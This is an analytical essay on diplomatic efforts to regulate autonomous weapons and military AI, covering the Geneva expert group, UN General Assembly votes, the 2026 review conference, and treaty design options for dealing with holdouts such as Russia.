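After three years of informal meetings, a formal group of government experts began work in 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. In December 2021 many governments wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but Russia, India and the United States were among those that refused. In March 2022, two weeks after invading Ukraine, Russia would not approve the expert group's agenda, complaining that flight bans kept its delegates from travelling, so the experts could meet only informally.

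In November 2023 the parties told the group to draft elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. Human Rights Watch's *killer robots un vote should spur action treaty* (2024) points out that this was not a mandate to negotiate. The Netherlands, as chair, kept revising a draft that delegates called the rolling text. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to begin negotiations. A year later more than 70 states supported it as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 5 September 2026 the convention's 128 parties agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold, however, calls the group's report heavily watered down.

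### The votes in New York

Supporters of a treaty also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority. Its resolutions aren't binding, but the votes show which governments object.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, committee vote, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
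| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Military AI, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Britain, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

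The committee figures come from the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), and the 2025 figures come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

The United States voted for the autonomous weapons resolutions in 2023 and 2024, then joined Russia in opposing all three resolutions in 2025. The earlier resolutions asked for little. The 2024 one set up informal talks in New York (Klare, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). The 2025 text went slightly further by asking the parties in Geneva to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations". This may have made it harder for the United States to accept, but it probably switched mainly because the administration changed.

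China abstained on the autonomous weapons resolutions in all three years rather than joining Russia in opposing them. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine were also among the 15 countries that abstained in 2024, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. These six presumably hesitated to rule out weapons they might need against Russia. Of the six, only Poland abstained again in 2025.

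Four of the five permanent members of the Security Council, all except China, voted against the resolution on nuclear command. It demanded human control over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. This is much broader than the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The four may have voted no because the broader wording could affect how they use AI to detect an attack or pass on orders.

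### The November 2026 conference

At the convention's review conference in Geneva, a group of seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pressed for a binding protocol. Russia held up the first day with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Løvold, who works for a group campaigning for a treaty, describes what happened to the text after that.

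Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday afternoon it became a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law. Supporters then kept making concessions to try to satisfy Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning on Saturday, they offered to negotiate "an instrument" that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three supporters had dropped all of these words.

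Delegates told Løvold that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Putnam described this tactic, in which a negotiator gains by pointing to limits set at home. It works especially well under a consensus rule, because the others can't outvote the government that uses it. In this case, the other delegations made repeated concessions and still didn't get a mandate to negotiate.

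Russia's objections were the most visible, and they spared the United States from blocking the text alone. JURIST reports that American delegates preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war are enough. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. If Russia had agreed to negotiate, the United States would have had to accept a mandate it disliked or object itself, so winning over Russia might not have been enough to secure one.

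The expert group has two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and the parties will then decide whether it is binding. According to JURIST, the Swiss diplomats who presided called this a significant step forward. The mandate's wording is slightly stronger than in 2023, when the group could only formulate elements of an instrument. But any party can still refuse a binding text in 2028, and the mandate gives neither Russia nor the United States a new reason to accept one.

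### The military AI summits

Since 2023 governments have also met at summits on responsible military AI, which produce voluntary statements and don't require unanimity. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. The hosts did not invite Russia. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, again including the United States, backed a more specific "blueprint for action". China sent a delegation but didn't endorse it.

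At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, and the United States and China refused. The text set out 20 principles, such as human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, and testing. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma over limits on military AI.

Leaving Russia out therefore didn't make agreement easy. Support from the largest military powers shrank as the texts became more specific and the American government changed, even though the commitments were still voluntary. The summits' advantage over Geneva is that willing countries can agree without the unwilling ones. The 35 countries could, for example, adopt common testing standards for their own weapons.

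### Russia's present course

Russia prefers to discuss AI in bodies where Western governments can't set the terms. In July 2025 it joined the other members of BRICS, a group of large non-Western countries, in a statement calling for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance. A year later it signed the agreement that founded WAICO. Because WAICO's decisions appear to be only advisory, Russia's signature shows that it wants to take part, especially alongside China, but not that it would accept limits.

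Russia's support for the UN also has limits. When the Security Council held its first meeting on AI, in July 2023, Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, doubted that enough was known about the dangers for the Council to treat AI as a threat to international stability. He wanted experts to discuss it in specialised forums, perhaps for several years. The specialised forum for autonomous weapons is in Geneva, where Russia can block any decision. Russia made the same argument when it complained that the General Assembly's resolutions would undermine the Geneva experts.

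In November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin were due to meet together for the first time, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump wanted to talk about nuclear weapons and the war in Ukraine. It is unclear whether the three leaders discussed AI. The understanding on military AI that Bessent described afterwards was between Trump and Xi, so even if it holds, it would not commit Russia or Ukraine, the two countries most likely to field large numbers of autonomous drones soon.

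### Which states could keep a treaty from taking effect

A government that fails to block a treaty during negotiations may still be able to block it by not ratifying, depending on the treaty's rule for entry into force. The table shows this rule for four arms treaties and who could block an AI treaty with the same rule, assuming that the United States and China were its founders and that all 193 UN members could join.

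| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Time from signature to entry into force | Who could block an AI treaty with the same rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban of 1963 | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | Two months | The United States or China |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The same three and 40 others | 20 months | The United States or China, or 152 other states together |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Any 65 states | Just over four years | No single state, only 129 together |
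| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | All of 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years | Any named state, probably including Russia |

The numbers in the last column come from subtraction. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule, 191 states besides the two founders could join. If 152 of them stayed out, only 39 would be left, one too few for the treaty to enter into force. Under the rule for chemical weapons, a treaty would fail to enter into force only if at least 129 of the 193 states stayed out.

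The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty shows the risk of requiring every capable state to ratify an agreement before it takes effect. India blocked the treaty that August at the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus. It objected partly because the treaty required India's ratification to take effect, even though India had said it wouldn't sign. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it in September by 158 votes to three. India could no longer block the text, but it could still keep the treaty from taking effect.

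The 44 named states were those that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Nine of them have not ratified the treaty or have revoked their ratification. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but haven't ratified, and the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, saying it was matching the American position. The treaty's organisation still built a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected all of North Korea's tests. But the on-site inspections the treaty provides for can't begin until it enters into force.

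If each named state independently has a 95% chance of ratifying within ten years, a treaty that requires ratification by two named states has a 90% chance (0.95²) of taking effect in that time, while one that requires 44 has about a 10% chance (0.95⁴⁴). In reality, one refusal can cause others, since Pakistan watches India, and China probably watches the United States.

A treaty can set a ratification threshold instead of naming the states that must ratify. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had to be ratified by 55 parties, including enough industrialised countries to account for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36% and Russia about 17%. Once George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, Russia could block it, because the other industrialised countries together had produced only 47%. In May 2004 the EU agreed to terms for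 Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and Putin promised to speed up ratification. Russia ratified that November, and the protocol took effect three months later.

An AI treaty could take effect once countries with a set share of the world's computing power have ratified it. On the UN scientific panel's figures for 2025, all countries except China would together have 85%, while the United States and China alone would have 90%. A threshold of 88% would therefore require both countries and give no other country, including Russia, a veto. The treaty would have to fix the shares at a past date, as Kyoto did, or a building boom in the Gulf could change who had a veto. Naming the two countries would be simpler, but other governments might accept a formula more easily than a text that singles out two powers.

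Negotiators can also let willing states go ahead without the others. The 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons in Latin America had demanding conditions for entry into force, but a state could waive them and be bound at once. Most governments did, and the ban applied to them for decades before Cuba became the last country in the region to ratify it, in 2002. A waiver would suit rules on incident reporting or rights, but not a cap on frontier training, because neither the United States nor China would want to be bound alone.

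### What to do about a holdout

When one country blocks a consensus forum, the others can take the text elsewhere. States did this with the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets rules for exporting weapons, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it on the last day of a conference in March 2013. Five days later the UN General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to three, with Russia and China among those abstaining. The treaty took effect in December 2014, and China joined in 2020.

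Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could try the same thing, and Løvold thinks serious governments will now have to work outside the Geneva convention. But the United States, the world's largest arms exporter, voted for the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, and the three governments that blocked it were fairly isolated. This time, the United States, Russia and Israel all oppose binding rules and all make the weapons. A treaty without them could still discourage other countries from buying autonomous weapons, as the landmine ban did for mines. It could also break down much as that ban did, with countries near Russia leaving once they felt threatened.

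The 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which states negotiated without the great powers, has not stopped countries outside it from using or supplying the weapons. Russia and Ukraine, which never joined, have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania left the convention in March 2025. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons should probably keep attending the Geneva talks while drafting their own text, so that they have one ready to sign if the talks fail again in 2028.

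Another remedy is to let a holdout join later, as China did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The risk is that a state uses the delay to improve its position. Because the Non-Proliferation Treaty set a cut-off date of 1967, a state that first tested a nuclear weapon after that date gained no better status by waiting. An AI treaty should have a similar rule that a country joining later must accept the existing cap, whatever it has built in the meantime. Otherwise a government could build a large cluster and then demand an exemption for it. Russia poses little risk of this at present, so the members of a frontier agreement can wait for it to join.

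Members of an agreement can also restrict trade with countries that stay out. The Montreal Protocol stopped its members from buying ozone-destroying chemicals from non-members and later from selling to them, which gave governments a reason to join. For AI, the obvious things to restrict are advanced chips and access to large data centres. Western governments already keep most of these from Russia, so a new Western ban would change little. China would have to take part, because it is Russia's most likely source of both. A US–China treaty could affect Russia more than another round of Western sanctions, provided China enforced it against a partner it values.

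Trade limits can't recover model weights that a Russian company has already downloaded, and they may also conflict with trade law. Governments can restrict trade for security reasons, and in 2019 a WTO panel accepted this defence from Russia, which had restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods after seizing Crimea. But the panel relied on the existence of a serious international emergency between the two countries. A peaceful country that merely stayed outside an AI treaty could argue that no such emergency existed.

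Benefits might work better for countries that want AI more than they object to limits. Countries that join could get early warnings, help with testing and access to strong models. But some help is hard to take back. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear test. Existing members should therefore offer access to models running on their own servers, since they can cut that access off, and be much more careful about sharing chips and model weights.

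It's harder to find something Russia wants that the others can give. In 2004 the EU could support its bid to join the WTO, but Russia now mainly wants relief from sanctions and recognition of its territorial claims in Ukraine. Offering either in exchange for a signature on an AI treaty would greatly harm Ukraine and would probably split the American and European governments. A seat in the discussions and a place on the warning network would be much smaller concessions, and might appeal to a government that cares about being treated as a great power.

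The members also need protection in case an outsider catches up. They can leave after a notice period, but a rule that lets them relax the limits together may do more to keep them in the agreement. In 1936 the United States, Britain and France limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 14 inches. Japan had walked out of the talks, so the treaty let its members exceed these limits if outsiders did. When Japan refused to accept the gun limit, the limit rose to 16 inches. In early 1938 the three governments asked whether Japan was building larger ships. Japan wouldn't say, and that June they raised the weight limit to 45,000 tons.

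Japan was in fact building the *Yamato*, a ship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. The members had reacted in time to stay together but had badly underestimated the threat. An AI treaty could likewise let members relax the cap if an outsider refuses to answer questions about a large new data centre. A member eager to race might exaggerate its suspicions, so the treaty should also require some physical evidence, such as satellite images or power use above a stated level.

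None of these remedies would limit Russia's own drones. Russia would have to agree to that, and it probably won't while it is at war in Ukraine. Nuclear command may be a more promising subject, because Russia has as much to fear as anyone from a false alarm. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and China affirmed the principle with the United States in 2024. Trump could ask Putin to make the same commitment. Putin could easily sign it, but nobody could verify that Russia was complying. In January 2022 Russia joined the other four permanent members of the Security Council in declaring that nobody can win a nuclear war, and seven weeks later it invaded Ukraine and put its nuclear forces on alert.
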